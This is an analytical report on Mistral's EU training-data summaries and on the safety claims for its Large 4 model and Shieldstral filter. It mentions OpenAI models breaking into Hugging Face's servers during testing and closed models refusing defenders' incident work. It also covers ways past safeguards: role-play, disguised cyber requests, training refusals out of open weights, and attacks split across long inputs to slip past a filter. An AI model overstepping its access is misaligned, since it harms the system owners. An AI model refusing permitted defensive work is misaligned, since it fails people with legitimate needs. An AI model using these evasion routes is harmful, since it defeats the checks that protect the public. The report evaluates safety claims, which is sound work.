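The form's question about licensed data has boxes for "yes" and "no". Mistral added a third box, "Other", and wrote that it signs "data access agreements" with rights holders or their representatives. A publisher can't tell from this whether Mistral pays for permission to train on copyrighted works or only for access to a database. The Commission would have accepted a "yes" without the licensors' names, since licensors already know about their own contracts.

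Mistral also buys datasets from other suppliers, some written or selected by people and some generated by AI. It describes them as meeting "industry-standards" but doesn't say whether they contain personal data or copyrighted works, though the Commission gives both as examples of what to include here.

Mistral also trained the 8B model on what people typed into its products. It wrote that users could opt out and that it applied "strict privacy safeguards", and referred readers to its privacy policy for details. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* exempts Le Chat Team, Le Chat Enterprise and the paid version of its API from this training. The terms of service that Stanford CRFM quoted in mid-2025 let Mistral train on the conversations of free users and of paying subscribers to Le Chat Pro and Le Chat Student, unless they opted out.

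The same terms allowed Mistral to train on feedback and on conversations that automated moderation had flagged, without mentioning an opt-out for either. Mistral acknowledges in its privacy policy that its data from the public internet contains personal information despite efforts to filter it out.

### What the summary tells a reader about safety

The summary contains no safety test results, and the form has no field for them. Because the summary does not show how often the 8B model refuses harmful requests, whether anyone red-teamed the model, or what dangers Mistral considered, readers still need outside tests for this information.

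The field on illegal content is the one most closely related to safety. Mistral says it looks for public datasets whose makers have already excluded illegal and harmful material with blacklists, robots.txt and automated classification. It then applies its own filters and safety classifiers and removes duplicates. Robots.txt is an odd item in that list, because website owners use the file to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, not to identify illegal content.

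Mistral gives no figures for how much material it removed or how much its filters missed. It also does not mention child sexual abuse material, which the Commission singles out along with terrorist content, although Mistral had signed the child safety pledge with Thorn. The Commission asks only for a general description, so Mistral may answer briefly, but a sentence on this subject would not have revealed any trade secret.

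Filtering the training data is especially valuable for an open-weight model. Someone who downloads a model can train away its refusals fairly cheaply, but if the model never learned how to make a nerve agent, they would have to find the information and train the model on it themselves. Mistral's filters may not help much with this, because its answer in the summary is mainly about illegal content, and much of the chemistry and biology that could help with a weapon is legal to publish. Mistral crawled academic repositories and patent portals, which make a model better at science and may also contain such material. The summary doesn't show whether Mistral removed any of it.

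A model trained on synthetic data can pick up the behavior of the model that generated it, including how readily it refuses requests. Mistral had published no safety tests for Medium 3, one of the models that generated this data for Ministral 3. Outside suppliers provided other synthetic data, and Mistral does not name the models they used.

### How the AI Accountability Lab grades the summaries

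The AI Accountability Lab gives each summary one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. The transparency grade depends on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade depends on whether readers can find the information and understand it well enough to act on it. The lab's *Methodology* breaks these qualities into 242 checks, such as whether a company has named its crawler or provided a working link.

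Each check has a weight from 1 to 25, according to how important the researchers consider the information. The score is the points earned as a percentage of the points available. If a part had only two checks, weighted 25 and 1, a company that passed only the first would score 96 per cent.

The lab assessed the summary for the 3B model on 4 August 2026. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for that model is almost word for word the same as the one for the 8B model, so the results apply to both. These are the AI Accountability Lab's scores, with those for individual parts rounded to whole numbers:

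| Part of the 3B summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| The document as a whole | 85% | 82% |
| General information | 74% | 91% |
| Public datasets | 49% | 44% |
| Private datasets | 67% | 100% |
| Crawled data | 40% | 40% |
| User data | 73% | 50% |
| Synthetic and other data | 58% | 0% |
| Copyright opt-outs and illegal content | 100% | 79% |
| Total | 57.93% | 58.93% |

Both totals earn a C, the grade for scores from 50 up to 60 per cent. The lab labels this grade "Marginal" and defines it as documentation that is not transparent and useful and has some major limitations. The crawled data most clearly lowered the result.

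Mistral received full marks for transparency on opt-outs and illegal content because it filled in those fields clearly, but the lab could not test whether the filters work. The lab assumes that a company's answers are true unless the document contradicts itself, so even an A would not prove that a summary is accurate. It also acknowledges that its weights are a matter of judgement. A researcher interested mainly in privacy would give more weight to user data and might rank the companies differently.

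When enforcement began in August 2026, the lab had assessed 38 summaries. Most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, so Mistral's was typical for transparency and slightly better than most for usefulness. The lab credited Mistral and Anthropic with writing separate summaries for models in the same family, whereas Google had used one document for models that differed significantly.

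By 2 December the AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 summaries, and Mistral's position had slipped. Thirty-nine summaries had a better transparency grade than the Ministral 3 models, and three had a worse one. For usefulness, 20 had a better grade and 27 had a worse one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+.

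The best grades went mostly to small or publicly minded developers. The Swiss AI Initiative got an A and an A+ for its open model Apertus, and Pleias got an A+ on both measures for two of its models. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) takes results like these as evidence that well-funded companies could meet the same standard. Those companies could do the work. But a developer that has chosen to be open about its data loses little by listing it, so the comparison doesn't show how much a full list would harm Mistral commercially.

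### When Mistral published the summaries

Companies must publish the summary by the day they put a model on the EU market, which for Ministral 3 was 2 December 2025. A week later, Open Future complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released models without a meaningful summary.

In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was questioning whether the leading companies' vague disclosures complied with the law. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, the researchers behind the grading method, searched for summaries until 12 January. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), they assessed the five they found and wrote that the major providers had published none. In March, they said that the leading developers had published none.

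The summaries for the 3B and 8B models both list "31/07/2025" as the date of their last update. This is almost certainly wrong, because the Commission had released the form only a week earlier, and both summaries include the models' release date, which was four months later. Mistral, however, recorded the last update of the 3B summary as 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained the power to fine companies.

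The simplest explanation is that Mistral typed the wrong year. It could also have started a draft in July 2025 and never changed the date. Even then, the summaries would still be late, unless Mistral published them by 2 December and nobody noticed.

That is possible but unlikely. The lab found Mistral's page by accident, so a failed search is weak evidence that a document did not exist. But Open Future had gone through Mistral's documentation and still found only a paragraph. Both summaries are also labelled "v.1", which suggests Mistral had not published earlier versions. If they first appeared on 31 July 2026, they were almost eight months late.

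### Summaries for Large 3, Large 4 and other models

Large 3 and Small 4 also have summaries, and the lab gave both the same two Cs as the Ministral 3 models. The lab's index of 2 December 2026 doesn't mention Large 4, either among the summaries the lab has found or among the 46 models that it thinks should have one and don't. The lab may not have looked at Large 4 yet, so it is unclear whether a summary exists. Mistral would have had to publish one by 6 October, when it opened the preview.

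The lab's preliminary list of missing summaries includes two of Mistral's coding models, Devstral 2 and Devstral Small. Mistral may have published their summaries somewhere less obvious, given how the lab found the others. The Commission instructs companies to publish the summary in a clearly visible place on their own websites and everywhere else they offer the model to the public, which for Mistral includes Hugging Face.

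### Copyright policy and crawlers

EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has opted out. The Commission encourages companies to link from the summary to a public version of their policy on respecting these opt-outs. Mistral instead outlines its measures and refers readers to its documentation site. Its crawlers:

- collect only from sources they can lawfully access
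- follow robots.txt
- don't bypass technical barriers.

Mistral also says it has contracts with data suppliers that respect opt-outs.

These measures depend heavily on robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can block a crawler by name. Mistral answered "NA" when asked for its crawlers' names. The lab objected that rights holders therefore could not tell when Mistral was collecting their content and could not block it.

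Mistral has since corrected this on its documentation site. In late November 2026, Mistral AI's *Mistral crawlers* listed MistralAI-Training as a crawler that collects web content for training and that website owners can block. MistralAI-User fetches pages for people who use Mistral's assistant, and MistralAI-Index builds its search index. Mistral says it does not train on what these two crawlers collect.

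The correction came after Mistral had stopped collecting data for the Ministral 3 models in July 2025. When Stanford CRFM checked the company's crawler documentation in mid-2025, it found information only on MistralAI-User. A publisher that wanted to keep its articles out of the models would probably have had to block all crawlers, including those of search engines, because it did not know the name of Mistral's training crawler.

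Robots.txt also covers only the website that publishes it, so an author can block crawlers from her own site but not from another site that has an unauthorised copy of her book. Common Crawl is another weak point, because Mistral's promises about its own crawlers don't cover how Common Crawl collected its pages. The lab cites a report in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl ignored paywalls.

Mistral has already faced an accusation of this kind over Large 3. In an AI-generated summary of press reports, the OECD's *Mistral AI Accused of Massive Copyright Infringement in Model Training* (2026) describes claims that Mistral trained the model on thousands of copyrighted books, songs and articles, that the model reproduced large parts of them, and that Mistral disregarded opt-outs. Outsiders can test the reproduction claim by giving the downloaded model the start of a text and seeing whether it continues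 word for word. They can't test the opt-out claim this way, because it depends on where Mistral got each copy. A list of domain names would help, but it wouldn't show which pages Mistral took.

### Trade secrets and the rights holders' reply

Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping the summaries short. Choosing and filtering data is a large part of what makes one model better than another, and a detailed list could help competitors copy those choices. Mistral is much smaller than its American rivals, so it has more to lose if they can learn from its work without publishing their own data.

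The Commission already allowed for trade secrets when it designed the form. It asks for less detail about private data than about public data, accepts very broad size ranges, and does not require companies to disclose the proportions of their data sources. It asks for names mainly where the data is already public, as with Common Crawl and crawled websites. A company that also omits those names is claiming trade-secret protection beyond what the form already gives.

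Open Future doubts that the lists would reveal much. It argues that the major developers all train on more or less the same public web content, so their top domains would look almost identical. This is plausible for general websites, but less so for the specialist sources that Mistral says it used for technical subjects. Open Future also argues that companies may be withholding their lists to avoid admitting this overlap, and suspects that each was waiting for another to publish first.

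Fear of lawsuits may be just as important. A published domain list would give rights holders evidence against the company, and Blankvoort and colleagues also see this fear as a motive for the industry's growing secrecy. For rights holders, the law exists to provide that evidence. Without it, they cannot check whether companies respected their opt-outs, and they cannot sue or negotiate a licence with much confidence.

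Major copyright holders also said in March 2025 that a draft of the Code set the bar "so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to authors and performers whose work the crawlers find (Fortune, 2025). Open Future had proposed precise figures on the size and make-up of the data, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* describes the Commission's ranges as a watered-down version of that proposal.

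Even a complete summary might not help authors much. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford University, compares data transparency rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. The AI Office checks whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it will not investigate whether a particular book was in the data. An author would still have to prove that in court or settle the dispute through mediation.

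Mistral has called the EU's opt-out system ineffective, although the copyright measures in its training-data summaries depend on it. In March 2026 its CEO, Arthur Mensch, proposed in the *Financial Times* that companies selling AI models in Europe instead pay a levy to support the cultural sector. In return, developers would not be legally liable for training on material publicly available online, according to Digital Today. Direct licensing deals would continue alongside the levy. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that Mensch accused Chinese companies of ignoring copyright rules and said Europe's fragmented laws put European developers at a disadvantage.

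In November 2026 Open Future took up the idea in *Sharing the Value of AI training*, which proposes a collective payment scheme tied to the training of models. Open Future argues that individual licences can't cover most of the content developers use, and that deals happen mainly between the largest companies on each side. Under such a scheme, an author might be paid without proving that a company used her book, so the domain list would matter less to her, though it would matter just as much to a data-protection authority or a researcher trying to find out what a model was trained on.

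## Mistral Large 4: safety claims for a model with strong cyber skills

Mistral promoted Large 4 as one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity and as the open model that most reliably refuses malicious cyber requests. Its benchmark scores largely support the first claim. The second depends on one average over three public test sets, which measures how the model responds as Mistral shipped it, not after someone has retrained the weights.

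### A preview, a version for testers and the final weights

When Mistral opened the preview on 6 October 2026, it said cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team the model before it released the weights. These testers would get "the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities", while the public used the moderated version.

Reducing the moderation was a sensible way to test a model whose weights would soon be public. Testers who meet few refusals can find out what the model can do, and an attacker who removes the refusals from a downloaded copy may end up with a similar model. But Mistral needed people to attack the moderated version to find out how well the normal guardrails work.

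Mistral also kept training Large 4 during the test period. In *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents that work in a command line, from 28 to 41 per cent. Unless Mistral gave the testers newer versions, they examined a weaker model than the one it published on 29 October.

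According to Stanciuc, Mistral describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises. But Mistral's release post quotes the American consulting firm Booz Allen, which ran the model on the firm's own benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Booz Allen said Large 4 found as large a share of the flaws as other leading cyber models, at an attractive cost. This is evidence that the model is useful, but it does not show whether Booz Allen tried to misuse the model or, if it did, what happened.

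Maier (2026) writes in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that Mistral had observed some cyber misuse in live traffic during the preview and was adjusting its guardrails. Cornelißen describes the same admission more cautiously, as an observation that the model could make attacks easier. If Maier is right, Mistral noticed the misuse because the model was running on its own servers, and it cannot monitor downloaded copies this way.

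### What the model can do

After finding a security flaw, a defender usually has to reproduce it by building an input that makes the program fail, and then write a patch that removes the flaw without breaking anything else. The Cyber Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, covers all of these steps. Mistral reports that the released model scored 51 per cent.

CyberGym-E2E, one of the tests in the index, uses real memory-safety bugs in open-source C and C++ programs. Such bugs let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and attackers can sometimes use them to take control. The released model scored 79 per cent, according to Stanciuc. Mistral had reported 82 per cent for the preview on what appears to be the same test, and called that the highest score of any model. The preview also solved 93 per cent of Cybench, or 37 of its 40 exercises from security competitions.

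Mistral's Pierre Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". The chart that Mistral published on the same day does not support the part about cyber:

| Open-weight model | Cyber Index |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% |
| Beam 1.0 | 34% |

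Two Chinese models scored higher than Large 4, and a third scored one point lower. Mistral's more modest claim, that Large 4 leads the open-weight models developed outside China, fits the chart. The chart includes only one other such model, Beam, from the American company Reflection AI.

Mistral's preview came first on the test, but Mistral itself explained that the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. As Maier notes, the result therefore partly measures refusal policy. It shows that Large 4 can reproduce flaws and complies when asked, but not that it would beat those models if they also complied.

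The same skills are useful to attackers. Stanciuc reports that some customers already use Large 4 for automated penetration testing, in which agents look for ways into the customer's own applications and write up what they find. An attacker would do much the same work on someone else's application.

### The refusal rate of 96.6 per cent

Mistral once left this problem to its users. In October 2025, Mistral's *Model weights*, a page of its documentation, still had the sentence that its open models "are not tuned for safety". A year later, Mistral wrote that Large 4 had built-in guardrails that could tell defensive from malicious cyber tasks. It gave these average refusal rates for malicious cyber requests:

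| Model | Average refusal |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% (96.6% before rounding) |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

The requests came from three public test sets that cover many kinds of harm, and Mistral used only the cyber-related prompts in each:

- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten equal categories. One of the categories is malware and hacking, so it supplies about ten cyber prompts.
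- StrongREJECT's 313 requests fall into six categories. None of these is specifically about cyberattacks, so Mistral had to pick out the relevant requests.
- AgentHarm has 110 malicious tasks, or 440 counting variations, for a model that can use tools such as a web browser. Cybercrime is one of its eleven categories.

Mistral's chart caption does not give the number of prompts. Given the size of the sets, the total was probably in the dozens, which would make the rates less precise than their decimal places suggest. If there were 59 prompts and Large 4 refused all but two, its refusal rate would be 96.6 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 88 to more than 99 per cent. Its lead over Kimi K3 would then be about two answers. The gap to DeepSeek V4 Pro is far too large to be chance.

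An average can also hide a low score on one benchmark. If Large 4 had refused every request from JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT but only 89.8 per cent of the agent tasks, the mean of the three rates would still be 96.6 per cent. Failing to refuse an agent task may do more damage than failing to refuse a request from the other two benchmarks, because the model carries out the attack with its tools instead of describing it.

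The refusal chart leaves out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the two open models that beat Large 4 on the Cyber Index, and includes an older DeepSeek model instead. Mistral words its claim carefully, calling 96.6 per cent the highest rate "we measure among open models", but the chart doesn't show how the most capable open models compare.

### Requests that are hard to classify

Large 4 does not seem to get its high refusal rates by refusing harmless questions too. It scored 79 per cent on the legitimate security tasks in CyberGym-E2E, so it refused at most about a fifth of them and probably far fewer.

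However, the benchmark tasks are framed as ordinary security work, while most of the prompts in the refusal tests state a harmful purpose. An attacker has no reason to state one. Someone who wants to break into a company could ask Large 4 to reproduce a flaw in software the company uses and say it is for a patch. The model can't check who is asking or who owns the system, and Mistral's two sets of results together suggest that it would help.

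Disguising a request can also work when the request is plainly harmful. Role-play got past refusals in two Mistral models from earlier in 2026 that had similarly high refusal rates. Mistral's refusal test would better indicate how Large 4 holds up against a determined user if Mistral had also run it with role-play or with attacks spread over several messages.

Anyone with some technical skill can also train the refusals out of an open-weight model. Maier points out that none of Mistral's refusal numbers measures this. Mistral could test it by retraining a copy of Large 4 on harmful examples, recording how much computing power that took, and running the same prompts again. It would also have been useful to compare the reduced-moderation version with the ordinary model on tests of attack skills. If the reduced-moderation version scored no higher, that would suggest a downloader could gain little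 attack capability by removing the guardrails.

### The documents published with Large 4

| Document | Known contents that bear on safety |
|---|---|
| Preview announcement, 6 October | The plan for red-teaming, the version with reduced moderation, cyber scores for the preview |
| Release post, 29 October | The refusal rates, cyber scores for the final model, the admission about misuse |
| Documentation page | The licence, version, context window and prices |
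| Hugging Face card | Features and settings, and a comparison with Chinese open models |
| Technical report | Announced, but still to come on 30 October |

In the preview announcement, Mistral promised more benchmarks and further details on the model's architecture and the methods used in the later stages of training. The details on training could explain how Mistral taught the model to refuse requests. On 30 October, Cornelißen wrote that a detailed technical report was due to follow.

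Searches in early December 2026 did not establish whether the Hugging Face card or the AI governance hub contains any red-team findings, tests for help with biological or chemical weapons, a safety framework or a summary of a Model Report. Maier's newsletter reviewed Mistral's safety claims in November and criticised several of them, but mentioned no red-teaming results. This is only weak evidence that Mistral has published none, because the newsletter is mainly about the model's performance.

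Red-team findings would be the most valuable of these documents. Mistral arranged for outsiders to examine a version with fewer protections, so it should know more than any reader about what the model can do when misused. It could publish a summary without helping attackers, such as the number of testers, the kinds of attack they tried, and whether their findings changed the release.

Tests on biological and chemical weapons would also help, because the refusal rates cover only cyber requests. Large 4 is a general model, and outside testers found in 2025 that older Mistral models answered most questions about such weapons. If Large 4 poses systemic risk, Mistral has to report on this danger to the AI Office. According to Franzen, the training run lasted roughly two months, which strengthens the case that Large 4 poses systemic risk.

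### What the licence controls

For three weeks, people could use the preview without knowing under what terms they would get the weights. On 9 October, Le Recul found that Mistral's documentation listed both the weights and the licence of Large 4 as "Coming soon", while the announcement used "open-weight" six times.

Large 4's short licence requires companies that sell hosted access, or whose affiliates do, to get Mistral's permission for every commercial use of the model. Cornelißen explains that a service is covered if outsiders reach the model through an API or hosted endpoint and have substantial control over its inputs, its parameters or the training data. Products that use the model for fixed functions are exempt, as are services that only forward requests to a model that someone else runs.

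The boundary is unclear for products in between, such as a chatbot in which customers can type whatever they like, because the licence doesn't define its term "meaningful control over the inputs". Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, companies need a separate agreement only once their group's revenue reaches $20 million. Mistral's licence has no such threshold, so even a small hosting company has to ask for an agreement.

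Cornelißen mentions no ban on harmful uses. People who pass on the weights only have to include the licence notice. A ban would give Mistral a legal basis for asking a website to take down a copy with the refusals removed, though it would not stop a criminal.

The rule on hosting could still help with safety, because Mistral's contracts with hosting companies could require them to filter and log requests. It is unclear whether they do, because such contracts are normally private. On release, Large 4 was available through OpenRouter, Nvidia and Microsoft Foundry as well as from Mistral.

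### Shieldstral, a filter for people who run their own models

Businesses that run Large 4 themselves need their own filter. Moderation 2, the latest version of Mistral's hosted moderation service, came out in March 2026 and also detects attempts to get around a model's guardrails, according to Mistral (2026). Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* states that Shieldstral, by contrast, is only available for people to run themselves.

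Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (4 August 2026) presents Shieldstral as a small open-weight model with 3 billion parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence. It can check text and images and fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral built it on the smallest Ministral 3 model and designed it to work with any AI model, not just Large 4.

Most such filters have a fixed list of harm categories, and changing the list means retraining the filter. With Shieldstral, the operator writes the rule as a question, such as whether a message promotes physical violence, and adds how strict the filter should be. Shieldstral reads the rule and the message and predicts a single word, "yes" or "no". The score depends on how likely it considers each word:

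score = probability of "yes" ÷ (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. Mistral counted any score above 0.5 as a violation in its tests. An operator who worries more about missed attacks than about annoyed users can set a lower threshold.

To teach Shieldstral to follow unfamiliar rules, Mistral wrote sets of rules that are easy to confuse. It then had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a similar one. Shieldstral had to learn to tell the rules apart, because recognising that a text was unpleasant would not have been enough.

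*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a small adaptable model can match or beat much larger ones with fixed categories. The scores in Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, mostly support this. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are really harmful with the share of harmful items that the filter catches. Shieldstral had the best score in four of 15 comparisons on harmful text and came within three points of the best in ten others. The exception was a set of toxic prompts in several languages, where it scored 70.3 against 86.1 for a filter from Nvidia.

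Shieldstral matches competing filters but still makes many errors. It scored 80.4 on one set of model answers. If it missed harmful answers about as often as it flagged harmless ones, it would let through roughly one harmful answer in five. The card has no separate score for cyber requests, which are hard for both a filter and Large 4 to judge because neither can verify whether a user owns the system they want to test.

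Unlike the cards for Large 3 and Medium 3.5, this card lists limitations that concern safety. Mistral warns that Shieldstral is less reliable in some languages, on very long documents and on text encoded or transliterated to hide its meaning. The warning about length matters for Large 4, which can handle a million tokens at once. Mistral trained Shieldstral on inputs of at most 32,000 tokens and recommends staying within that limit, so an operator would have to check a long agent session in pieces and might miss an attack spread across them.

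Few people seem to be using Shieldstral. Hugging Face at one point showed 166 downloads of it in a month, compared with 90,921 for Medium 3.5. Download counts are a rough measure of use, since a company can download a model once and use it for years, but most people who run Mistral's models evidently don't get their filter from Shieldstral's Hugging Face page.

### Whether defenders need a model that doesn't refuse

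Mistral argues that refusals in closed models hurt the people they are meant to protect. Defending software often starts with proving that a flaw is real, and safety filters can block that step, while attackers increasingly get around the same filters. A provider may also cut off access during an incident, when the defender most needs it.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best example of refusals hindering defenders in a real emergency, even at a company that knows AI well. OpenAI models broke into the company's servers during testing, and Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. According to Nolan, those models refused much of the work because of their guardrails, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

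The incident is weaker evidence for releasing Large 4 in particular, because Hugging Face found a suitable open model three months before Large 4 existed. Mistral added a European alternative, which some organisations have reasons to prefer over Chinese models. Stock told Nolan that a developer could tweak a model to leak a company's secrets and that China might restrict exports. But a security team willing to use any open model already had several to choose from.

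Maier objects that the argument "cuts both ways", since attackers can download the same weights and train the refusals away. Defenders also need more time. When a model finds a flaw in a widely used open-source library, they have to write a patch, publish it and wait for thousands of organisations to install it, while an attacker with the same model can exploit the flaw at any organisation that hasn't installed the patch yet. As Mistral says, attackers do get around the filters of closed models, but that takes effort and the provider can close their accounts, and neither obstacle applies to a downloaded model.

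Hardware is a modest barrier. Stanciuc reports that the compressed version of Large 4 runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 processors. That is too much for a hobbyist, but an organised group could easily rent them.

Mistral's strongest reply is that Large 4 changes little for attackers, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro are also open and scored higher on the Cyber Index. This is probably true for now. But defenders can download those models too, so Large 4 also helps them less than Mistral suggests. If every developer reasons this way, none will hold a model back, however capable open models become.

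A developer can help defenders without publishing a model's weights, as Mistral did in October when it gave vetted partners a version with reduced moderation. Those partners depend on Mistral's servers, but the company has also let businesses install a proprietary model, Medium 3, on their own premises. A hospital or bank with such a copy could keep using the model if its provider cut off access, and the weights would not be public. However, only organisations with a contract would get a copy, which would exclude most of the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software and have to fix many of the flaws these models find.
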